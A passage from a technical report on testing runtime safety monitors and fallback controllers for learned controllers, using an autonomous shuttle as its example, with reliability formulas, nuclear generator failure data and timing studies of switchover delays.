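| Continuous self-test with 90% coverage, full test every 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | About 1 event a year |
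| Full test every 10 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 1 event in 11 years |

The harm rate is ten times as high with the self-test as with a full test every ten hours, even though the self-test runs thousands of times more often. The self-test misses 10% of the faults, and these can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours, so running it even more often would barely help.

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, shows the same limit with a shutdown valve that develops 0.016 dangerous faults a year. With one full test every four years, during a shutdown, the chance that the valve fails on demand is 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months finds the faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, and lowers the chance to 0.015. Even an hourly partial test could not bring it below 0.014, because only the full test finds the remaining faults.

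The result therefore depends heavily on the coverage figure, which often comes from the manufacturer. Hauge and colleagues report that predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of the rates plants have experienced, and they list optimistic estimates of coverage among the causes. If the shuttle's self-test found 60% of dangerous faults instead of 90%, the monitor would be out of action four times as often as its designers believed.

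The published formulas look more complicated than these but contain the same parts. For a single channel, the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) multiplies the combined rate of detected and undetected dangerous faults by the channel's average downtime. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and its downtime figure includes repair time. Repair time counts only if the system keeps operating during the repair, because nobody is exposed while the shuttle waits in the depot for its monitor to be fixed.

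### Rare demands and frequent ones

Multiplying the demand rate by the chance that the monitor has failed works only when demands are rare compared with tests. HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate *D* times the test interval *T* should be far below 1. For the shuttle, with a test every 1,000 hours, the product is 0.1, which is just about small enough.

A more general formula starts from the fault. Faults arrive at rate *λ*, and each causes harm if a demand comes before the next test. If *λT* is small, and the operator repairs the monitor after any accident, averaging over the time left until the test gives

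harm rate ≈ *λ* × [1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*)].

The expression in brackets is the earlier one with *D* in place of *λ*. When *DT* is small, it is close to *DT*/2, so the harm rate is close to the familiar *D* × *λT*/2. For the shuttle, the full formula gives a harm rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ from the approximation.

Suppose the shuttle moves to a crowded city centre, where its learned controller gets into trouble every 10 hours. The general formula gives about one harmful event per 100,000 hours, which is the monitor's fault rate. After almost every fault, a demand now occurs before the next test, so the 1,000-hour test prevents only about 1% of the harm. Simple multiplication gives a harm rate of 0.1 × 0.005, or one event every 2,000 hours. This is too high because the monitor fails only about once per 100,000 hours, and the first accident after a failure leads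 to its repair.

This is why IEC 61508 uses dangerous failures per hour, instead of failures per demand, to measure safeguards that face frequent demands. Self-tests still help these safeguards if they act fast enough. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that detected faults hardly matter if the system moves to a safe state in time. In the city centre, self-tests that detect 90% of dangerous faults would cut the shuttle's harm rate to about one event per million hours.

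A demand can also act as a test, but with a single monitor, the fault is discovered through an accident. With two channels, the working one can handle the demand while the other's failure to respond reveals its fault. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated such a pair. With long test intervals, the harm rate first rose with the demand rate, then fell as demands began to expose single failures, then rose again because more demands arrived during repairs. At intermediate demand rates, the formula for rare demands overestimated the harm, and the formula for frequent demands could underestimate it. Demands reveal single failures only if someone checks after each one whether both channels responded and records the result.

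The boundary between the two cases is partly a convention. Hokstad calls it somewhat arbitrary in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt (2024) derive one formula that covers rare, frequent and intermediate demands in *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency*.

### Failures that more frequent testing does not remove

As *T* shrinks, *λT*/2 goes to zero, which would make a constantly tested safeguard perfect. Real ones have a further chance of failure, *q*, that stays the same however often anyone tests them:

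P(failure on demand) ≈ *q* + *λT*/2.

Part of *q* comes from the strain of the demand itself. RVS's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes the standard's note that demands and tests can cause failures, and that tests cannot detect such failures in advance. For example, a relay that has worked 500 times may weld shut on the next operation.

Other faults stay hidden because tests differ from real demands. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port, so the test never shows that dirt has blocked the main openings. They also mention a valve that closes in every test but lacks the force to close against high pressure. More realistic tests would help, but Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) point out in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that deliberately upsetting a running process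 is often impractical or even dangerous. The shuttle's operator has the same problem with testing full emergency stops in traffic.

If *q* is 0.001, the shuttle's failure probability is 0.006 with a test every 1,000 hours and 0.00105 with a test every 10 hours. Testing 100 times as often therefore reduces the failure probability by a factor of less than six.

The *λT*/2 formula does not apply to design errors. It describes a part that works after each test and may break later, whereas a design error is present from the first hour. Suppose the shuttle's fallback miscalculates on steep downhill roads, where 5% of demands arise. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour to the harm rate, ten times what a dead monitor adds when tests are 1,000 hours apart. Daily tests in a flat depot would never find the error, but one test on a hill could find it for every bus in the fleet, and correcting it would remove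 it permanently.

RVS gives software a chance of failure per demand, because inputs arrive unpredictably, and treats that chance as constant over the product's life. RVS rejects the argument, made by some engineers, that probability has no place in the analysis of software because a program that fails on a given input will always fail on that input. The chance of failure per demand differs from PFDavg, which measures how much of the time a part is unavailable. With the downhill error, the fallback is always available but gives the wrong answer.

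IEC 61508 requires numbers only for random hardware failures and handles design and human errors mainly through rules about how people do the work. Hauge and colleagues find this understandable, since the rates of such errors are hard to predict and differ between sites. They still prefer to quantify these errors, because they can be the main reason a safeguard fails. A rough estimate of *q* seems better than leaving it out, which amounts to setting it to zero.

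An outdated assumption fits neither term. The heavier battery raises the shuttle's chance of failure as soon as the operator fits it, but the shuttle will still pass a test that only confirms that the brakes come on. The natural time to check for this kind of fault is after every change to the vehicle or its software, regardless of the test schedule.

### Does a part age more slowly when it is off?

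So far, *λ* has been the same whether a part is running or waiting. That is unfair to idle parts, because a computer that is off does not heat up and a stationary pump does not wear its bearings. Suppose the shuttle's monitor develops dangerous faults at *kλ* while it is off, with *k* below 1. It can't test itself in that condition, so every fault waits for the full test, and the chance that it is dead is *kλT*/2. A running monitor with a self-test is dead with probability (1 − DC)*λT*/2. The monitor that is off does better only if

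*k* < 1 − DC.

With 90% coverage, the idle monitor would have to age less than a tenth as fast as the running one. That would be hard to achieve because an idle monitor is still exposed to corrosion, damp and road vibration. Starting up also strains it. If it failed to start once in 2,000 attempts, that alone would equal the running monitor's total chance of being dead.

The balance changes for parts whose self-tests find little and whose wear comes mainly from use, such as a hydraulic pump for emergency braking. It also changes for a part that runs without being exercised. A spare brake link that carries only status messages ages all day, yet a fault in its ability to carry braking commands is no easier to detect than if the link were off. If only the full test would find the fault, switching the link off is better for any *k* below 1, as long as the link starts reliably.

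Briefly switching on an idle part for a full test reveals faults early while still letting the part age slowly. If a monitor aged half as fast while off and a mechanic tested it every 10 hours, the probability that it was broken would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, not counting failures to start or any wear from the tests.

These comparisons assume that a part that passes a test is as good as new. This is reasonable for many electronic faults but not for corroding parts, seals or batteries, whose fault rate rises with age even if they pass every test. If ten damp years made a connector's fault rate five times higher, it would need a full test every 200 hours to be as dependable as it was when new with a full test every 1,000 hours.

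## Does exercising a backup keep it working?

A test can reveal that a part has failed, but somebody still has to fix it. A few machines benefit directly from running, since regular use keeps oil on a diesel engine's bearings, but running a computer program does not improve its condition. For most of the shuttle's safeguard, exercise therefore helps only by revealing faults sooner, and only if it uses the part that contains the fault.

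### Five ways to exercise a safeguard

The simplest test gives a part a problem whose answer the designers already know. The shuttle's monitor could receive a stored scene in which the shuttle is travelling at 15 m/s with an obstacle 10 m ahead. The shuttle needs 22.5 m to stop, so the only correct verdict is "unacceptable". A monitor stuck on "acceptable" would fail this test immediately, even though it would get through millions of ordinary checks. However, the system has to block the test verdict from reaching the brakes, and if that block sticks, the test has disabled the safeguard. The stored scene also enters the system after the sensors, so the test can't detect a dirty lens. Nor can it reveal that a heavier battery has made the monitor's braking figure wrong, because the designers used the same figure to work out the answer.

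A watchdog timer is a counter, preferably on separate hardware, that forces a restart or a stop when it reaches zero. A working program resets the counter in every cycle, so a crash lets it run out. In a crude design, a background routine resets the counter and can keep doing so after the monitor's main task has stopped. Better watchdogs also react to a reset that comes too early, or send the program a number and accept the reset only if the program returns the correct result of a calculation. Even these mostly check that the program is running on time. A watchdog can have latent faults too, so engineers should withhold the reset at start-up and confirm that the watchdog reacts.

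In fault injection, engineers add an error or a simulated danger, such as a phantom obstacle, to the live data and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. If they let the alarm through, the test also exercises the switch, the fallback controller and the brakes. This version needs an empty road because the bus brakes when nothing is there. Fault injection tests only for dangers that somebody thought of, and it tests only the equipment after the point where the data is changed. Putting a foam obstacle on the depot road would also test the cameras.

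If the fallback computes commands in every cycle, engineers can compare them with the learned controller's. This is difficult because the two should usually differ, for example when the learned controller holds 15 m/s while the fallback brakes. They should roughly agree when the bus is stopping anyway, at a bus stop or a red light. A fallback that doesn't call for braking there, or that repeats one number for a minute, is broken. But the comparison can't reveal a wrong distance estimate that both controllers use, because they will still agree. It also can't reveal a fault in the brakes or the cable to them, because it takes place before the commands reach the cable.

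The last method is a scheduled takeover in harmless conditions. For example, the operator could let the fallback brake the shuttle at one quiet passenger stop each morning. This sends real braking commands through the switch, cable and brake interface. However, it tests only gentle braking from low speed, and it doesn't test the monitor if a timer starts the takeover.

| Method | Monitor | Fallback controller | Handover path | What can still be wrong |
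|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-test with known answers | Tests the calculation | Tests the calculation, with its own stored cases | Not tested | Sensors, cables, outdated assumptions |
| Watchdog timer | Shows that it runs on time | Shows that it runs on time, with its own watchdog | Tests only the watchdog's own connection, when someone makes it fire | Verdicts and commands that are wrong but punctual |
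| Fault injected into the monitor's inputs | Tested from the injection point onwards | Tested if the takeover goes ahead | Tested if the takeover goes ahead | Sensors, dangers nobody thought to inject |
| Comparison of commands | Not tested | Shows gross errors when both controllers should brake | Not tested | Errors that both controllers share, hard braking |
| Scheduled takeover | Tested only if it triggers the takeover | Tested in gentle braking | Tested | Recognition of danger, takeover at speed |

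The nearest thing to a full test combines two of these methods. On an empty depot road at 15 m/s, engineers inject a phantom obstacle, let the backup take over and measure where the bus stops. This would expose the stuck monitor, the corroded connector and the heavier battery, which would carry the bus beyond the stopping distance used by the monitor. It would not test whether the monitor can detect a real pedestrian in fog.

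### Diesel generators at nuclear plants

When an American nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply, diesel generators have to start, connect to the emergency circuits and run until the supply returns. These generators are cold standbys, as this report uses the term, and operators exercise them far more often than they need them. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers 234 generators in the plants' main emergency power systems. In 2022 these had 3,868 demands to start, about one every three weeks for each generator. Tests typically make up over 95% of the demands. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) gives newer counts.

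| Stage | Failures, 1998–2022 | Failures, 2024 | Failures in real losses of power, 2003–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 282 in 105,430 demands | 8 in 3,828 demands | 0 in 597 demands (1.3 expected) |
| Connecting, and the first hour | 303 in 91,980 demands | 9 in 3,325 demands | 1 in 347 demands (1.1 expected) |
| Running after the first hour | 263 in 252,074 hours | 6 in 7,589 hours | 4 in 5,346 hours (6.3 expected) |

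The last column addresses an old worry in the nuclear industry, that a generator might pass its tests and still fail in an emergency. Ma counted the failures when a circuit had really lost voltage, which happened about once per generator every eight years, and compared them with the number predicted from the industry's average failure rates, which come mostly from tests. The real failures were in line with the predictions at all three stages.

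This evidence is reassuring but weak. By the rule of thumb used earlier for takeovers, 597 starts without a failure show only that the chance of failure is below about 0.5%, and the average failure rate in the comparison was 0.22%. Generators could fail twice as often in real emergencies as in tests, and these figures might not reveal it.

The figures also don't show how much the testing helps. If every failed start came from a fault that developed while the generator stood idle, generators should fail half as often in emergencies as in tests. This is because a test comes at the end of the interval, when a hidden fault is twice as likely as it is, on average, when an emergency occurs. More frequent tests would then make the generators more reliable. If the failures came instead from the strain of starting, the two rates would be equal and more frequent tests would not help. We would expect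 about 0.7 failures in the 597 real starts in the first case and 1.3 in the second. There were none, which is consistent with both explanations.

The trend over time doesn't show whether exercise keeps generators working either. Between 2013 and 2022, the number of starts per reactor rose and the chance of a failed start fell. More exercise could explain the drop in failures, but so could better maintenance, new parts or the closure of troublesome plants. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar generators on different test schedules.

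The counts are more useful for showing where the failures are. Failures while connecting and in the first hour come mainly from the control equipment and the circuit breaker that joins the generator to the plant. A test that ran the engine without connecting it would not reveal a faulty breaker, just as the shuttle's logs of good braking commands don't show the corroded cable. Ma's generator counts also leave out the sequencer, which is part of the handover path. It disconnects the equipment on a dead circuit and reconnects it in steps, so that the generator doesn't have to pick up everything at once. *Five reasons emergency generators fail when you need them*, a trade article from Consulting-Specifying Engineer, lists the automatic transfer switch first among its reasons for failure in ordinary buildings and notes that owners often neglect to test it.

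Test results also depend on what counts as a pass. Ma generally records a slow start as a failure only if it takes more than 20 seconds, whereas most plants' specifications typically allow less than 10. Similarly, a takeover test on the shuttle that recorded only whether the brakes came on, and not when, would pass a backup that braked too late.

A short test also reveals little about whether a backup will last through a long emergency. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators* finds that the reliability of backup generators outside the nuclear industry can vary more than tenfold with the quality of maintenance. Even a well-maintained generator on its own has only an 80% chance of lasting through a two-week power cut. The shuttle's fallback has to work for only a few seconds, but one that had to drive a robotaxi to the next motorway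 exit would need longer tests.

The generator record supports regular testing of the power supplies, switches and brakes needed to take over from a learned controller, but it provides almost no evidence about the monitor. A generator's control system only has to detect a loss of voltage, and one loss is much like another, so a test can closely resemble the real event. Neural networks, however, go wrong in varied situations, many of which the monitoring equipment registers as normal.

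### Recovery code that nobody had run

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used programs for storing or processing data across many computers. All five programs are meant to survive the loss of individual machines. In 48 of the failures, which the researchers called catastrophic, all or most users still lost service or data.

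In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software first detected and reported a minor error, but the code meant to handle it did the wrong thing. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. In 35% of the catastrophic cases, the error-handling code was empty or only wrote to a log, shut everything down in response to a harmless error, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. In one case, such unfinished code took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23% of the catastrophic cases, the code was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the mistake.

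The remaining 34% were harder. In one case, a computer with faulty memory read block after block of good data and reported each one as corrupt. The coordinating program accepted the reports without checking them and marked the good copies as permanently damaged, which caused a massive loss of data for everyone. The recovery code worked as intended, but its designers had not anticipated false reports from a faulty computer. A shuttle monitor that relies on a single failing sensor could make the same mistake.

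Ordinary use seldom reaches this kind of code. Of all 198 failures, 77% required more than one triggering event, and the order of the events usually mattered. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the recovery code and constructing a test that forces the program to run it. The same reasoning supports injecting a phantom obstacle instead of driving until the learned controller makes a mistake. Such tests can be simple, since a test of a small part of the program could reproduce 77% of the failures, and nearly all the failures could be reproduced with three machines or fewer.

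They also wrote a program that looks for the crude mistakes without running the code. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems, most of which already used good checking tools. It also found five empty error handlers in its own code.

The sample behind the 92% included only failures, so it left out errors that recovery code handled correctly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The figure therefore does not show that recovery code usually fails. It is also high partly because these systems are built to survive small faults, so they go down completely mainly when recovery goes wrong. And 21 of the 48 cases came from a single program, HBase.

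A program that handles a phantom obstacle correctly once will handle an identical one correctly again, barring timing or memory faults, whereas a connector can corrode between tests. The first run of a software test therefore finds the most faults, and later runs should vary the conditions.

For a learned controller, this applies to everything that happens after the monitor flags a problem: the switching logic, the fallback's code and the return to normal driving. It doesn't apply to detecting the problem. In these failures, the software almost always reported an explicit error before the recovery code failed, but a neural network that steers towards a parked van reports no error.

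### Amazon's argument against fallbacks

Some engineers go further and argue that a rarely used fallback is worse than none. Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes this argument in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He distinguishes failover, which repeats a task on another copy of the same service, from fallback, which uses a different method to get the same result. Amazon almost never uses fallback.

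His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds beside its products. The database that held them couldn't keep up with requests, so each web server got its own cache, a store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds. Instead, the whole website went down, along with Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database.

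Gabrielson argues against fallbacks in general, partly because they are hard to test. Engineers can simulate one failed request, but not the overloaded or half-broken system in which real requests fail. The fallback can also fail, or add load when the system can least bear it, and its bugs stay hidden until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. He also asks why, if the fallback is more dependable, nobody uses it all the time. He recommends making the main method more reliable, letting whoever sent the request handle the error, or running both methods continuously and using each one's answer some of the time.

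Much of this depends on being able to return an error. A web page can omit a shipping speed, and a customer can reload it. A bus moving towards an obstacle at 15 m/s keeps moving even if its software reports an error. The equivalent for the bus is to stop, which requires a controller to apply the brakes. If the learned controller is wrong, another controller must do this.

Improving the main method is good advice, but it isn't enough when nobody can verify the learned controller. Gabrielson also asks about using the second method all the time. The shuttle can't do that and still carry passengers, because its fallback is more dependable only in that it does nothing but stop. Even Amazon leaves room for reduced service in some cases. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests a queue that can hold customers' changes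 while the main database is unavailable.

Two of his points do apply here. The first is that a fallback that is safe on one machine may be harmful on thousands. If a faulty map update triggered the monitors in 4,000 shuttles in the same minute, each shuttle might stop correctly, but together they could block the streets to ambulances. Tests on single vehicles would never show this.

The second is Gabrielson's advice to exercise a fallback in production as often as possible if the system really needs one. A server might choose at random between two answers, but the shuttle can't choose at random between "hold 15 m/s" and "brake". At a bus stop, though, both controllers should stop the vehicle, so either can be used. If the fallback made one passenger stop in ten, its cable and brake interface would be used daily. Amazon also sends login credentials to its servers hours ahead, so that the servers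 can keep working if the service that issues the credentials fails. Similarly, the fallback could send the brake unit a new stopping plan every cycle, which the unit would follow if all messages stopped. That would help if a controller went silent, but the monitor would still have to reject wrong commands.

### How often to test

The estimates in the previous section treated a test as free. Often it isn't, because the safeguard can't protect anyone while a mechanic is working on it. If each test removes protection for *τ* hours, the share of time without a working monitor is

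*U* ≈ *λT*/2 + *τ*/*T*.

The first term is the hidden faults and the second is the testing. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, at *λ*/2 = *τ*/*T*², so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*τ*/*λ*).

For the shuttle's monitor, with *λ* = 10⁻⁵ per hour and a six-minute test (*τ* = 0.1), the best test interval is about 141 hours, or every 12 days of service. The monitor is then unavailable 0.14% of the time, half because of faults and half because of tests. Testing every 1,000 hours raises this to 0.51%, and testing every 10 hours is worse still, at 1.0%. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since halving or doubling the best value raises total unavailability by only a quarter.

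This is a real drawback for the nuclear generators. Ma reports that in 2024 they were out of service for about 1.4% of the time their reactors were running, roughly three times the combined chance of failing to start or failing during the first hour. The figure does not separate tests from maintenance and repair, which may account for most of that time.

If a test removes no protection, *τ* = 0 and the second term vanishes, so the formula no longer gives a reason to wait between tests. The shuttle's operator could run the six-minute test in the depot every morning, while the bus is parked and empty. Hidden faults would then disable the monitor for 0.006% of service time, less than a twentieth of the downtime under the best schedule for testing on the road. Testing two monitors in turn would also keep some protection in place throughout.

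Self-tests short enough to fit between ordinary checks don't reduce protection either. If they have 90% diagnostic coverage and the bus stops when they find a fault, the rate of faults left undetected is 0.1*λ* instead of *λ*. The best interval between tests on the road then rises from 141 to 447 hours, and the unavailable time falls to 0.045%.

Tests can also do damage. Suppose one test in 1,000 leaves the monitor disabled, because a technician forgets to remove a bypass or bends a pin, and nobody notices until the next test. The monitor is then disabled for an extra 0.1% of the time however often it is tested, because more frequent tests cause more of these mistakes but also uncover each one sooner. A quick self-test after the full test would remove most of this extra downtime.

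Wear that builds up with each test does make frequent testing less attractive. If every test raised the monitor's fault rate by 0.1% of its original value, ten years of daily tests would raise it to almost five times that value, while tests every 141 hours would raise it by about a third. Daily depot tests would still be better for the monitor, which would be unavailable 0.03% of the time, compared with 0.16% under the less frequent tests. For a part that wears mainly in use, such as a hydraulic pump, less frequent testing could be better. Ma's generator study lists ageing and wear among the causes of failure but does not separate out the wear caused by tests.

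Some tests create the danger that the safeguard is meant to stop. To see an implanted defibrillator work, a doctor must deliberately set off the deadly heart rhythm that the device corrects. A successful test shows that the device and its wire worked that day, but the wire can still break three years later, and nobody would repeat such a test every three weeks. A randomised trial can weigh the test's risk against its benefit by comparing patients who had the test with patients who didn't. Such a trial would not show how often to test a bus's emergency stop, which endangers nobody on an empty road.

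Bus operators could use the same method. Suppose a fleet of 4,000 shuttles were split at random, with half of the monitors tested on the road every 141 hours and the other half every 1,000 hours. Each half would face nearly 900 demands a year. Dead monitors would account for about one failure a year in the first group and four or five in the second, so it could take several years to tell the difference from chance.

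## How quickly must the fallback controller take over?

A fallback controller can pass every test and still take over too late. The shuttle has to start braking while an obstacle is at least 22.5 m away, and several steps must happen before the brakes take hold. Designers add up the time these steps take and check that the total is shorter than the time left before the vehicle leaves the recoverable set.

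### Adding up the delays

Suppose a stationary obstacle is ahead of the shuttle and the learned controller wrongly holds 15 m/s. The table gives invented worst-case times with the fallback controller in warm standby.

| Step | What happens | Longest time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera records the scene and software works out the distance to the obstacle | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
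| Waiting | The result arrives just after a check and waits for the next one | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
| Confirmation | A second check has to agree, so that one bad reading doesn't stop the bus | 0.10 s | 1.5 m |
| Decision | The monitor computes its verdict and operates the switch | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Start-up | The fallback loads the latest state and computes its first command | 0.05 s | 0.75 m |
| Actuation | Pressure builds in the brakes | 0.20 s | 3.0 m |
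| Total | | 0.60 s | 9.0 m |

Everything before actuation belongs to the switchover delay, the time from the onset of danger until the fallback's commands reach the actuators. Here it is 0.40 s, and the brakes need another 0.20 s. During a total delay *t* the bus covers *vt* metres, so the monitor has to treat the obstacle as a danger once its distance falls to

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 9 + 22.5 = 31.5 m.

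With an obstacle *d* metres ahead, the shuttle leaves the recoverable set after (*d* − 22.5)/15 seconds. At 40 m, that is 1.17 s, about twice as long as the takeover needs. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, it is only 0.5 s, and the takeover can come too late even when every part works.

This calculation assumes that the shuttle holds its speed during the delay, but a faulty learned controller might speed it up. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adapts a set of formal driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that allows for this by assuming the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can throughout the response time. If the shuttle could accelerate at 2 m/s², it would be travelling at 16.2 m/s by the time the brakes worked, and the trigger distance would rise from 31.5 to 35.6 m.

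The delays also vary from one cycle to the next. Adding up the worst-case delay of every step gives a cautious estimate, because the worst cases rarely coincide. Using the averages instead would be a mistake, since perhaps half of all takeovers would take longer than their total.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault until it could cause a hazardous event, if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take no longer than this interval. The reaction ends when the vehicle reaches a safe state, or an emergency mode that keeps it safe until it can reach one. The fallback controller's braking can count as such a mode.

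For planning a takeover, the interval should end at the last moment when braking can still prevent a collision. With the obstacle 40 m away, the shuttle would hit it after 2.67 s, but the brakes have to take hold within 1.17 s.

The interval also limits which self-tests can catch a controller fault in time. Suppose the learned controller's computer sends a heartbeat every 0.1 s and the fallback takes over after three missed beats, so detection takes about 0.3 s. A self-test that runs once a minute might find the same fault far too late to prevent a crash that is a second away. That test is still useful for the monitor, because a fault there does no harm until the monitor is needed.

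When a learned controller makes a mistake, the start of the interval is harder to identify than when a wire breaks, because no part has failed at a particular moment. If a neural network overlooks a parked van, the interval in practice starts when the situation becomes dangerous, and the time available depends on the scene. An engineer can set one worst-case interval for a dead computer at the design stage, but the shuttle's monitor has to recalculate the remaining distance in every cycle.

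### Why a slower takeover means more takeovers

Every delay moves the trigger line further from the obstacle, and ordinary driving crosses a distant line more often. Suppose the learned controller makes its normal stops at a comfortable 2.5 m/s², half the emergency rate, and aims to stop *g* metres behind the car in front. At speed *v*, it still has *v*²/5 + *g* metres to go. The monitor triggers if fewer than *vt* + *v*²/10 metres remain. The difference between the two is

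*v*²/10 − *vt* + *g*,

which is smallest at *v* = 5*t*, where it equals *g* − 2.5*t*². A normal stop therefore avoids a takeover only if the bus leaves a gap of more than 2.5*t*² metres. Doubling the delay makes the necessary gap four times as long.

| Monitor | Total delay | Trigger line at 15 m/s | Gap needed for a normal stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks a second, two must agree | 0.6 s | 31.5 m | 0.9 m |
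| 1 check a second, acts on the first alarm | 1.4 s | 43.5 m | 4.9 m |
| 1 check a second, two must agree | 2.4 s | 58.5 m | 14.4 m |

Checking once a second instead of continuously adds as much as 15 m of travel, or 7.5 m on average. If the shuttle normally stops 2 m behind a queue, the monitor never interferes when it checks ten times a second, but would order an emergency stop at almost every queue if it checked once a second. Requiring two alarms to agree should reduce false alarms, but here it makes the problem worse because the monitor must wait another full second for the second check.

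The cold standby described earlier takes 20 seconds to start, so it would move the trigger line out to about 331 m. Few city streets have a clear view that long.

### The Ulm experiment

Dehler and colleagues at Ulm University have a test car that can send its trajectory planning to a nearby server over a 5G network, which saves computing power and energy on board. The car's own planner stays loaded but inactive as a warm standby. They made an object appear in front of a simulated car and timed its reaction over 500 runs. In 99% of cases, the car reacted within 0.319 s using its own planner and within 0.450 s using the server, so a car that relies on the server needs more room.

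Their system classifies each situation as safe, guarded or dangerous. A situation is safe if the car has enough room even with the server's slower response. It is guarded if there is too little room for that, but enough for the car to switch to its own planner and respond. It is dangerous if there is too little room even for the switch. In the guarded state, the server keeps planning while the car's own planner starts running at a low update rate and receives its settings for an emergency response. If the situation becomes dangerous, the system only has to raise the update rate.

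Dehler and colleagues triggered the rules ten times in each of three scenarios. Switching back took 95.76 ms on average without the preparation and 53.69 ms with it. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels about 0.63 m in the 42 ms saved, or 2% of the shuttle's trigger distance.

The safety calculation uses 99th-percentile response times but only an average switching time, so many switches will take longer than the calculation allows. The researchers argue that the 99th percentile is enough because a car that plans ten times a second would exceed it about once every ten seconds, and the next cycle would probably be on time. This is convincing if slow cycles are isolated, but the researchers also point out that dense traffic slows these systems down, so slow cycles may cluster when the car most needs a quick response.

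The guarded state can also be very short. The server's response takes 0.450 s, and the car's own planner plus the switch takes 0.373 s, a difference of 0.077 s. If the shuttle approached a stationary obstacle at constant speed, it would pass through the guarded state in less than one planning cycle, leaving no time to prepare anything. In the Ulm simulations, however, the guarded state lasted 15.5 time steps on average before the situation became dangerous, probably because much of the traffic was moving in the same direction, so the gaps closed slowly.

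The team then made eight drives on two-lane roads in Ulm, with a second car deliberately creating close encounters. They added 0.3 s to the assumed response times, which lengthened the required distances and made critical situations easier to produce. Seven times the situation became guarded and then safe again, so the car avoided a switch that a simpler rule would have made. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous, with the local planner prepared. Four times it went straight from safe to dangerous, so the planner was not prepared for four of the ten switches, which were also the most sudden. In one of the prepared cases, the situation became guarded about six seconds before it became dangerous, which was far more time than the planner needed.

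This experiment tested a remote planner, not a learned controller. The local planner took over because other vehicles were too close for a slow response, not because a command was wrong. The experiment is good evidence of how long a software switch takes, but because of the added 0.3 s, the road counts don't show how often such switches would occur in normal use. A drawback of the earlier trigger is that, in simulation, the method used the server less than the group's previous methods did in most scenarios.

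### Time used and time available in two robots

Another step is often slower than starting the fallback. In *VLA-Corrector*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026) timed a monitor for robots whose learned policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policy can plan 50 movements at once, which the robot then carries out without using new images. The monitor predicts how the image should change after each movement and compares this with what the camera records. If the mismatch is too large in five consecutive checks, the system discards the remaining movements and the policy plans again.

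Each check takes 26.96 ms of computing on average, but it runs while the robot is moving, so the controller waits only 0.008 ms for it. The robot arm in the physical tests makes ten movements a second, and none of 500 measured checks took longer than the 100 ms available. By the rule of thumb used earlier, up to about 0.6% of checks could still overrun, or about one every 17 seconds. The timings come from a data-centre chip, and a smaller computer on board a vehicle might be slower.

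Waiting for five checks to agree takes much longer than the computation. Pan and colleagues calculate that the robot stops following an outdated plan about 400 ms after the mismatch begins, though they did not measure this delay. The new plan takes another 243 ms. A bus at 15 m/s would travel nearly 10 m in the total of about 640 ms.

In this design, the same policy replans instead of handing over to a separate fallback controller, and a correction steers it back towards the expected course. The correction improved results more than the timing of the replanning did. In simulated tasks, replanning at regular intervals succeeded 61.3% of the time. Replanning when the monitor raised an alarm succeeded 62.4% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 67.1%.

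Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, measured how much time there is to respond when a robot is falling. They trained a monitor to predict whether a balancing controller, the fallback, could still steady a walking humanoid. They then simulated thousands of walks in which the robot was pushed. With the strongest pushes, the monitor first predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 s before the robot's torso hit the ground.

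By then it is probably too late for the balancing controller, so this time is mainly useful for limiting the damage. The balancing controller takes over at a much lower threshold. With the strongest pushes, it took over in 20.2% of trials, and falls dropped from 12.2% to 8.9% of trials. Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every fall, and they attribute the remaining falls mainly to heavy random variation and sensor noise in the simulation. In those trials, either the warning evidently came too late or the balancing controller couldn't prevent the fall even with enough time.

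The 0.58 s average is also the wrong time budget, because the fallback controller must take over in time after the shortest warnings too. The shuttle's 0.60 s takeover would be too slow even for the average warning. Feng and colleagues showed the monitor working on a real robot but did not publish warning times measured on that robot.

### What the fallback needs to know

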